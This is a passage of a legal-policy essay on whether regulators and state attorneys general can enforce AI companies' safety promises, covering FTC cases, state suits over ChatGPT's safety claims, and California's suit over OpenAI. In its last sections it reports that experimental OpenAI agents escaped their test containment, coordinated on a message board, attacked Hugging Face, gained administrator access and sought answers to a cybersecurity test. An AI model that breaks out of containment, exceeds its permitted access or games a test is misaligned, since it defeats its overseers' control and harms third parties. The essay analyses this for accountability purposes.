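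In a blog post published while Lina Khan chaired the agency, FTC staff wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", and turned to fraud, impersonation, surveillance and discrimination. They did not say that the FTC lacks the power to act on a false promise about catastrophic risk. But the FTC has limited staff and has to choose its cases, and safety frameworks deal mainly with the kind of danger that the staff had set aside.

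The FTC's summary of its AI work up to January 2025 can make its work on AI safety look more extensive than it was. In it, the FTC wrote that it had "required companies to substantiate claims about AI safety". The footnote to that line, which also covers claims about bias and efficacy, lists companies such as Drizly, an alcohol-delivery service, and Chegg, a homework-help company. These cases were about how the companies handled personal data, and none of the companies in the footnote develops frontier models.

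The FTC's more recent AI cases mostly concern claims about what a product could do or how much money it would make. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several of them, and the table also includes an earlier case from the FTC's summary.

| Company | What it told customers | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text drew on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries | The model had learned mainly to classify academic writing |
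| Air AI | Buyers of its conversational AI product would probably earn substantial income | The company had no adequate support for its claims |
| MindSift and two other firms | Their "Active Listening" service used conversations from smart devices to target advertisements | The service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists |
| NGL Labs | AI moderation filtered cyberbullying out of its anonymous messaging app | The claim was false |

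The NGL case is the closest of these to a dispute over an AI safety promise, because the company had advertised a safeguard. The FTC could check whether bullying messages got past it. In the Workado case, which ended in a final order in 2025, the agency could compare the advertising with the material used to train the model. It would need a different kind of evidence to show that OpenAI's safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk that had never materialized.

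In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system before using it on shoppers, or to monitor the system's errors afterwards. An AI developer's lawyers could learn something from the case about what testing the agency expects. But the FTC's theory was that Rite Aid had failed to prevent harm to consumers, which did not require the agency to show that the company had broken a promise.

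The FTC has since become less willing to hold AI companies responsible for what their customers might do. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. After he became chairman, President Trump used his AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review its orders and seek to modify or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. It reasoned that the complaint had not described a violation of the law, because Rytr had not deceived anyone itself and had no reason to know that its users would. This probably makes promises more important. If the FTC will not act against a developer merely because someone could misuse its model, it can still bring a more familiar kind of case over the developer's own claims about preventing misuse.

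TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, counted thirteen consumer-protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website in March 2026. None appeared to have been decided on the merits by a court, the Commission or an administrative law judge. None of the cases in the FTC's summary or DiResta's article is based on a frontier safety framework, a system card or the White House commitments, and the FTC does not appear to have filed a case based on any of these since.

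On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. This followed several security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to an Axios report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Axios's source said that the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. The FTC would need both kinds of document to compare what the companies did with what they told the public.

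The day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading AI developers signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, writes that the FTC can enforce these too. Kelley Drye made the same argument, which the FTC has not yet tested on the first set of commitments.

### An implied promise of accuracy

The FTC's most ambitious reading of AI companies' promises so far concerns the truthfulness of model outputs, not catastrophic risk. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a single national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

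The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* by a vote of 2-0. Only two of the Commission's five seats were filled at the time, both by members of the president's party.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that AI companies, by marketing their systems as tools for solving problems, promise "explicitly and implicitly" the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC adds that consumers have learned to trust these systems, and cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. It concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its system toward another objective without disclosing it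 is therefore likely to be deceiving them.

A company does not break the implied promise when its model invents a fact because of the limits of the technology, though it could still face legal trouble for understating how often this happens. The FTC is concerned with deliberate choices, such as training a model to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. The company's motive makes no difference. The FTC says that a company may deceive its customers even if it steers outputs to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's law on AI discrimination as an example. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

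A company can avoid the problem by telling consumers what its system prioritizes. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Steptoe notes that the proposal gives relatively little guidance on what would be enough.

### Objections to the proposal

Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC has assumed that companies made the promise its theory depends on. He argues that the agency's own policy on deception requires it to find that a company made a particular claim. If the claim is implied and its meaning is not evident from the company's words, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understood the words to make that claim.

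Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights advocacy groups, looked for that evidence in the proposal and found no surveys, complaint data or studies of consumer understanding. The figure about unchecked answers does not provide it either. People may accept an answer because checking it is tedious, and the figure does not measure what objectives they think the developer built into the system.

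The FTC has never needed a survey for every implied claim. It told Eli Lilly that a sentence about encryption implied appropriate care in general, and most people probably do expect a chatbot to try to answer truthfully. But the Lilly claim came from one company's privacy policy, while the proposal attributes a single promise to a whole industry whose advertising varies. The three groups point out that the proposal's footnote quotes two quite different claims. xAI calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

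The groups also argue that there is no neutral version of a model for the FTC to protect. After a model learns statistical patterns from text, developers have to train it further to make it useful, which involves choosing which answers to prefer. The groups contend that the First Amendment protects these choices as speech, and that the FTC would end up judging which outputs are accurate enough. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

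The free-speech objection would not protect most safety promises. The three groups accept that the FTC has "ample authority" over AI companies' security representations and marketing claims. They object that the agency wants to move from policing companies' statements about their products to policing the products' output.

TechFreedom had raised a more basic objection in March, before the proposal appeared. It argued that the FTC's 1983 policy on deception summarized decided cases, but there were no decided AI cases to summarize. The group also quoted Ferguson's own 2024 criticism of the FTC for trying to announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

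The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not bind courts. Judges would give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and the lack of evidence about consumers would count against it. An AI company under investigation might still change its product or advertising to avoid a court ruling on the question.

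### Choosing which promise to find

If the FTC adopted its proposal, it could affect safety measures as well as political ones, because safeguards also steer a model away from what some users ask for. When Astra openly refuses to help with a cyberattack, the user can see the refusal, so it would be hard to call it deceptive. Quietly giving a weaker answer would be closer to the conduct the FTC describes. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's description of that conduct as steering outputs "toward unexpected objectives". The FTC's examples concern ideology and discrimination law, and it may not want to apply the theory to security. But a developer that relied on hidden safeguards would have reason to advertise its safety policy more prominently, because that promise could serve as the disclosure the FTC wants.

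The words "safe, accurate, and secure" could support several cases. The FTC relied on "accurate" and inferred that Anthropic would not steer Claude toward undisclosed objectives. It could have relied on "safe" and inferred, much as it did with Lilly, that Anthropic takes reasonable steps to find and control dangerous abilities. Reasonable consumers might draw both inferences. The FTC Act does not specify which one the Commission should pursue, and the president had ordered it to address accuracy. Under different leadership, the agency could find a different promise in the same advertisement. A court could reject the FTC's inference, but it could not make the agency bring a case about safety.

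## State lawsuits over claims that ChatGPT is safe

State attorneys general can sue over a safety promise without waiting for the FTC. Between June and October 2026, ten of them sued OpenAI for telling the public that ChatGPT was safe. Florida sued on June 1, eight more states on October 14, and Texas on October 23. In November, California sued separately under its Unfair Competition Law over the Hugging Face attack.

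Every state has a consumer-protection law against deceptive practices, and many legislatures modeled theirs on the FTC Act. Florida's law requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and the state supreme court's test for deception is close to the FTC's.

Even for a first deception, Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. A judge would have to decide what counts as one violation. Florida says the state has millions of ChatGPT users. If each of a million users counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though a court could award far less.

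### The ten suits

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman as defendants. Four of the ten counts rest on Florida's consumer-protection law. Only one of these is mainly about deception, and the others concern unfair practices, unconscionable practices and the collection of children's data. The remaining six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida could therefore win on the ground that ChatGPT is dangerous even if it loses every argument about what OpenAI promised.

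Florida wants Altman held personally liable, and alleges that he overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test the model GPT-4o. Many of the state's allegations about him concern statements he made to directors and colleagues. Those statements could not have misled consumers, who never heard them, but they might help show that he knew about the risks.

The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Six of the eight, along with Florida and Texas, had written to Altman in August, after the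 agents' attack. In that letter, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products".

The states were following a method that had just worked against Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Private lawyers could profit from repeating that success. Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for the OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, so its pay would depend on what the state recovers.

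Texas sued under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a state law on children's online safety. Its petition borrows heavily from Florida's complaint, which attributed OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)". *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the Texas version, which has "Texans" in place of "Floridians". Ashley Keller, an outside lawyer, worked on both filings. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. OpenAI will probably bring this up, though it doesn't make the petition wrong.

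Several states want more than a change in advertising. Texas asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to require OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator. Some of the eight states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

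These remedies are a poor fit for a deception claim. If the wrong is a false statement, a court would normally order the company to stop making it or correct it. The states would have a better case for controls on the models themselves under their unfair-practices or public-nuisance claims. Even then, a judge would have trouble enforcing an order to demonstrate alignment, for much the same reason that the Eleventh Circuit rejected the FTC's order to LabMD. State courts applying state law need not follow that decision, but they would still need a way to tell whether OpenAI had complied.

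### From vague statements to checkable ones

Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page. On that page, the company describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The state's first numbered paragraph reads in full, "Not so." The table lists this and other statements that Florida attacks, roughly from the vaguest to the most checkable, with a judgment on how a court would probably treat each.

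| OpenAI's statement | What Florida sets against it | Puffery or fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o and dissolved two safety teams | Puffery, if taken alone |
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | The free version does not check users' ages; ChatGPT encouraged some users to kill themselves | Probably puffery |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events; ChatGPT invented court cases | Puffery as a comparison, but it may imply a factual claim about reliability |
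| Social media posts presenting ChatGPT as a way to manage healthcare | In one study, people using AI misdiagnosed conditions as often as people without it | Probably an implied factual claim |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury | Factual, at least as to "by default" |
| ChatGPT agent beats human performance on data science tasks "by a significant margin" | Nothing about those tasks | Factual |

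Florida stretches the sentence about OpenAI's mission by treating it as an assurance that ChatGPT is safe to use. In the full sentence, OpenAI defines safety as enabling AI's benefits by mitigating its harms, and calls that part of its mission. A company could sincerely have that mission and still sell a dangerous product. The FTC did read a similar substantive promise into Microsoft's vague claim about Passport, but no judge reviewed that reading. Florida has a better argument if it asks the court to consider the mission statement together with OpenAI's advertising to families, since a reasonable consumer might take them to mean that parents need not worry.

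"Built with safety in mind" is also hard to disprove, because OpenAI only has to show that its designers thought about safety, which they plainly did. Florida would have to persuade the court that ordinary parents take the phrase to mean that the designers made ChatGPT safe.

The sentence about teenagers is more promising for the state. "Helps" is a hedge, because a safeguard can help without always working. But "by default" suggests that the protections operate without any action by a parent. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification, and that parents receive warnings only in limited situations and only if they have linked their child's account to their own. A court could check both allegations. Florida also bases its fraud count partly on this sentence, so the meaning of "by default" could matter a great deal.

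OpenAI has a good reply if it made the statement about teenagers after adding protections, because evidence from before those protections would not show that the statement was false when made. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length, died in April 2025, and the study in which researchers posed as teenagers came out that August. OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September. Florida would then need tests of the version of ChatGPT that the statement described.

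Some of Florida's other evidence does not closely match the statements the state is challenging. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots, and the state also cites a case in which a Stanford researcher posing as a troubled teenager talked to an unnamed "AI chatbot". In the medical study, the AI did not improve people's diagnoses, which would undermine a claim that it helps but would not show that using it was more dangerous than going without it. Florida offers no evidence against the most precise claim in the table, about data science, and although that claim can be checked, it does not help the state's case if it is true.

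Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. It quotes no advertisement that makes this claim, and the closest thing it cites is the *Preparedness Framework*. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the framework called for outside auditors and "post-PhD professionals" to examine high-risk systems at length. Florida alleges that OpenAI instead evaluated GPT-4o for one week so that it could launch the model a day before Google released a competitor, and it quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

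This is a rare attempt to use a frontier safety framework against a company in a consumer case, and it has two problems. First, Florida itself says the requirement applied to high-risk systems, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk. Second, the framework was about catastrophic dangers, while most of the harms in the complaint come from long conversations with individual users. OpenAI could have run every test in the framework without discovering that GPT-4o was too agreeable. Florida could answer that the rushed evaluation still contradicts OpenAI's general assurances about safety, whatever the framework required.

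### The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. People can still disagree about what the 20% is a percentage of, even though a pledge with a number looks much easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" safeguards.

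Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and added another 2,000 over the next four years. If "secured to date" means compute secured by the day of the announcement, the pledge requires 20% of 100, or 20 units. If the pledge also covers the compute added later, it requires 20% of 2,100, or 420 units, which is 21 times as much.

The Florida Attorney General's Office adopts something close to the larger reading. It alleges that Altman promised the team 20% of "OpenAI's computing power", omitting the words "secured to date", and it dates the pledge to 2022. It relies on an article in *The New Yorker* rather than OpenAI's announcement. It also alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on what one researcher called "the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

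On the smaller reading, those percentages do not necessarily show that OpenAI broke its promise. In the example, the full 20 units would be less than 1% of the 2,100 units OpenAI had by the end. The real team lasted only about ten months before OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. Suppose OpenAI's total had doubled to 200 units by then and the team had used 1% to 2% of it, or 2 to 4 units. If the 20 units were spread evenly over four years, the team should have received about 4 units in ten months, so OpenAI would have been somewhere between half the expected pace and nearly on schedule. A court would need OpenAI's actual records, and would have to establish what total the 1% to 2% refers to and which months it covers.

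The four years do not end until July 2027. If OpenAI promised the compute for the research problem rather than to that particular team, it could still try to show that other teams had used the remainder. Meeting the promise this way might be fairly easy if it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, since that is probably a small part of what OpenAI has now. The state could respond that a company still carrying out a four-year commitment to a team's work would not dissolve the team after ten months. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI's computing records could rebut it.

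A reasonable consumer who read OpenAI's sentence would probably take the smaller reading, because "to date" is an ordinary phrase and appears in the same sentence as the number, not in fine print. But someone who only heard about the pledge would probably remember that OpenAI was giving a fifth of its computing power to safety. *The New Yorker* and Florida's lawyers seem to have understood it that way. Under the FTC's rule for ambiguous claims, OpenAI could be liable if a significant number of reasonable consumers took the larger reading from something OpenAI itself said. Florida would therefore do better to find an interview or post in which an OpenAI executive left out "to date" than to rely on a journalist's paraphrase.

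Probably few consumers relied on the pledge under either reading. OpenAI announced it in a post about research that also invited researchers to apply for jobs. Those researchers had reason to care how much compute the team would get, but they weren't reading the post as consumers choosing a chatbot. An attorney general generally doesn't have to identify a consumer who relied on a statement, but the statement still has to be material. The pledge was about future systems that might escape human control, so a parent deciding in 2023 whether to let a child use ChatGPT would have learned almost nothing from it.

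Florida may have recognized this, because it does not list the pledge among OpenAI's deceptive representations. The pledge appears in the section on Altman's management, and the deception count includes it only because that count incorporates all the factual allegations. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits treat the unfulfilled pledge as part of a façade of safety, along with OpenAI's nonprofit status and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Klibanoff's and Smalley's reports on Texas's petition do not mention the pledge.

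The pledge is more useful to the state as evidence than as a separate claim. If OpenAI told consumers that it put safety first, the state could cite the shortfall in pledged compute to show that it did not, without having to prove that anyone had read the 2023 announcement. OpenAI would still dispute the size of the shortfall. The pledge would be harder to use in support of Florida's fraud count, because a broken promise is normally fraud only if the speaker never intended to keep it.

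### OpenAI's defenses

In public, OpenAI has mostly defended its record. After the October suits, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". This statement is itself a new safety promise. "Industry-leading" is often puffery, but a court could check whether many competitors lack the protections.

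OpenAI has so far argued its defenses mainly in private suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a student killed two people after asking ChatGPT about guns and media coverage of shootings. It does not appear to have filed a full response to any state's deception claims. When it does, it will almost certainly argue that its safety statements were puffery, but that defense would probably defeat only the claims based on vaguer statements.

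OpenAI could also cite its disclaimers. ChatGPT's interface warns users that it can make mistakes, and Florida alleges only that the advertisements it cites omit such a warning. If the state court follows the FTC's approach, a routine notice will not cure a misleading advertisement, especially if people see it only after they have started using the product. The notice also addresses accuracy better than safety, since a parent who reads that ChatGPT may get facts wrong would not conclude that it might help a child plan a suicide.

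OpenAI gave a more pointed warning in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, acknowledging that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. OpenAI could call this disclosure, while Florida calls it proof that the company knew of the danger. Both could be right, since consumers rarely read technical reports. But it would be unfortunate if companies concluded that candor about a model's dangers only helps the people who sue them. A court could make that less likely by treating the report as a reason for OpenAI to correct its advertising, and by giving the company credit for any corrections it made.

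Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network from many claims over its users' posts. OpenAI would have a harder time using it because ChatGPT composes its own answers. Even if the law did cover those answers, a claim that OpenAI falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe concerns marketing that OpenAI wrote itself, so it does not treat the company as the publisher of someone else's words.

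OpenAI has made a free speech argument in at least one of the Florida State cases, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the response of a woman whose husband died in the attack. If a court held that ChatGPT's answers were protected speech, the states would find it harder to get orders controlling what it tells people. But the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so OpenAI could win that argument and still have to defend its statements about safety.

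OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger. The company contends that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

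The argument that ChatGPT is not a product could defeat Florida's two product-liability counts, but it would not defeat the deception count, because the state's consumer-protection law covers services as well as goods. Causation also matters less for that count, since Florida can seek an injunction and civil penalties without tracing a particular death to a particular advertisement. It matters much more for damages and for the fraud count. Florida asserts that consumers in the state relied on OpenAI's assurances, but it doesn't name any of them.

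The most shocking facts in the complaint do little to fill that gap. Nothing in Florida's account suggests that the gunman chose ChatGPT because OpenAI had called it safe, and the people he shot may never have used it. Their deaths may help show that a claim of safety was false, but not that believing it harmed anyone. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT after seeing the statement about teenagers would be a much better witness of that harm.

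### The rulings so far

The courts have decided only where Florida's case belongs. *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury. Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was bringing no federal claims, though one count relies on OpenAI's alleged violations of a federal children's privacy law. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was safe or what OpenAI had promised.

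On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT while the case continues (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). No court appears to have ruled on that request or on the meaning of any of the statements in the ten suits. Each case is in a different state's courts, so judges may interpret the same sentence differently.

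### Safety statements in the private suits

Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI as well. Bernard and Hendrix report that the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four new injury suits on October 14, on top of about a dozen earlier ones. Many of these suits are now coordinated in a single California proceeding. The plaintiffs mostly complain about what ChatGPT did in particular conversations, but those conversations can contain safety promises too.

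According to Florida's summary of a lawsuit by Joshua Enneking's family, ChatGPT told Enneking that it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans. He died by suicide in 2025, and the family alleges that no report was made. A court could check that statement far more easily than the phrase "core to our mission", and Enneking received it directly, when it might have affected what he did.

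OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT made up the safeguard and the company never promised it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer false information about bereavement fares. American courts need not follow that decision, but if one did, OpenAI would be responsible for safety promises that nobody at the company had written or approved.

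## California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges in its complaint that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over two and a half days, in roughly 17,600 separate actions (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

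California's suit bears more directly on safety frameworks than the other state cases do, because it challenges what OpenAI said about testing, containing and monitoring models inside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked how closely it was watching its own experiments, whereas a parent could discover that ChatGPT gives teenagers bad advice by trying it.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement about the 15-state letter to OpenAI, describes the company as having "released" an experimental model in July, whereas California describes a test. The difference matters because OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm is a condition for deploying a model, so OpenAI could argue that it did not apply to a model still being tested. California therefore needs promises that also cover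 testing.

### From the attack to the complaint

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. In a longer report published on August 26, it acknowledged that the models had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had reached an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 over its corporate restructuring. In September he announced an investigation of the attack, and he served a subpoena on September 30. According to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint, OpenAI announced on September 25 a pause in training its most capable models and ended it on October 1, the day after the subpoena.

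Bonta says OpenAI obstructed the investigation. He says the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Even if Bonta is right, withholding documents from an investigator would not show that the company had misled the public. The 47 days between the September subpoena and the lawsuit were also not long for collecting records of dozens of incidents. The dispute probably matters most for what comes next, because Bonta can now request the same records in discovery, and a judge can penalize OpenAI for withholding them.

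OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. The legal weight of this gap depends on how OpenAI described the 27. If the company presented them as a full list, the list was misleading, but California has a harder argument to make about the undisclosed incidents if OpenAI presented the 27 as examples or as the cases it had finished investigating.

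A court would also need to know what counts as losing control. Bonta's examples are serious, including attacks on code databases and on foreign government databases of health information. But an agent opening a forbidden web page might also count as an incident, and a total of 80 doesn't show how many were serious.

### What OpenAI is said to have promised

The California Attorney General begins the case by citing four assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave its users and the public. The table lists each one with California's account of events and a reply OpenAI could make.

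| Assurance, as California describes it | What California alleges | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources | It was watching, but did not recognize the signs |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control from Hugging Face, days later | Robust monitoring can still miss something |
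| Its test environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | Agents broke out, and in another attack gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | It described its precautions and never guaranteed that they would hold |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections it builds into released models | Testers have to remove some protections to find out what a model can do |

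The first assurance, of "constant" oversight, is the most promising for California because OpenAI's logs should show whether people or software were watching at a particular time. The second and third again raise the question of whether OpenAI promised a procedure or a result.

California paraphrases OpenAI in this list, and its paraphrases may be stronger than the originals. Promising a test environment "sufficiently fortified" to prevent escape is a much bigger commitment than promising an isolated one. Florida's lawyers changed the meaning of OpenAI's compute pledge by leaving out the words "secured to date", and a judge would want to see OpenAI's exact sentences here too.

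Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking a private policy could not by itself have misled anyone, though the policy would help show what OpenAI thought was necessary. But one of the policies at issue, the *Preparedness Framework*, is public. According to Headwaters Wire, whose report is partly AI-written, the complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for.

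The framework fits California's case better than Florida's because it covers dangers such as agents that carry out cyberattacks. Florida relied on it in a dispute over long conversations with individual users. OpenAI could answer that it describes the framework's safeguards as illustrative. That would help against the charge that it broke the framework, but less against the charge that readers came away believing someone was keeping watch.

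### Three ways to break the Unfair Competition Law

The complaint brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California's Supreme Court treats these as alternatives, so Bonta needs to prove only one. A court would use OpenAI's statements differently under each of the three.

Under the "unlawful" branch, California treats a violation of another law as unfair competition too. OpenAI's promises would matter here only if another law made them binding. A California statute has done this for privacy policies since 2004. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a policy, and it makes breaking that policy illegal in certain circumstances. SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to follow their published frameworks.

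Bonta does not cite SB 53 in the caption of his complaint, which lists only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The reports by Xinhua and Johnson do not mention it either, nor does Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The body of the complaint may still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can borrow a statute without naming it in the caption. If Bonta does borrow it, a judge will have to decide what the framework required OpenAI to do and whether OpenAI did it. Without SB 53 or a law like it, breaking the framework is not unlawful in itself.

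He could also base a claim on a computer-crime law. The judge would then have to decide whether a company "knowingly" breaks into a computer when its agents do so without being told to, and could decide that without reading any of OpenAI's promises.

The "unfair" branch is less settled, because California's appeals courts use at least three tests for it in consumer cases. Some courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others require the practice to conflict with a policy set out in a specific law. A third group uses a test like the FTC's, which requires substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid.

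The weighing test would probably suit OpenAI best. The company could argue that someone has to find out what dangerous models can do before they are released, and that testing them with every protection on would underestimate them. That is a good reason to remove protections, but it doesn't justify weak containment and if anything makes containment more important. The FTC-style test would suit California better, since Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an experiment it knew nothing about. Under any of these tests, OpenAI's statements would serve mainly as evidence. If the company had told the public that experiments like these needed constant oversight, it would struggle to argue later that oversight was optional.

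The meaning of the promises is the central question only under the "fraudulent" branch. California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Despite the branch's name, it does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular person relied on the statements. This helps Bonta, who alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring them would be much worse, but either would make a claim of constant and effective oversight misleading.

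OpenAI could still argue that its customers did not care how it ran its experiments, since ChatGPT works the same whether or not the company's test environment is secure. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." Although the locks worked, the court accepted that some buyers care where and how a product is made, and compared them to people who want kosher food or diamonds that did not finance a war. Some people might well avoid an AI company whose experiments lead to attacks on strangers. California's best example would be a business that connects OpenAI's agents to its own computers, because it has a more direct interest in how OpenAI runs its experiments.

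### Who decides, and what it could cost

In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges, not juries, decide cases under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the government asks for civil penalties. Either side can ask the judge for a written statement explaining the decision. So if California's case goes to trial, it is more likely than most to produce a reasoned interpretation of what OpenAI promised, not just a verdict.

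The total penalty depends on how the judge counts violations, which the statute leaves open. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which would mean very little to OpenAI. Counting misleading communications instead could make the total far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge in that case had counted hundreds of thousands of individual communications. OpenAI has published far fewer blog posts than that, but each has many readers.

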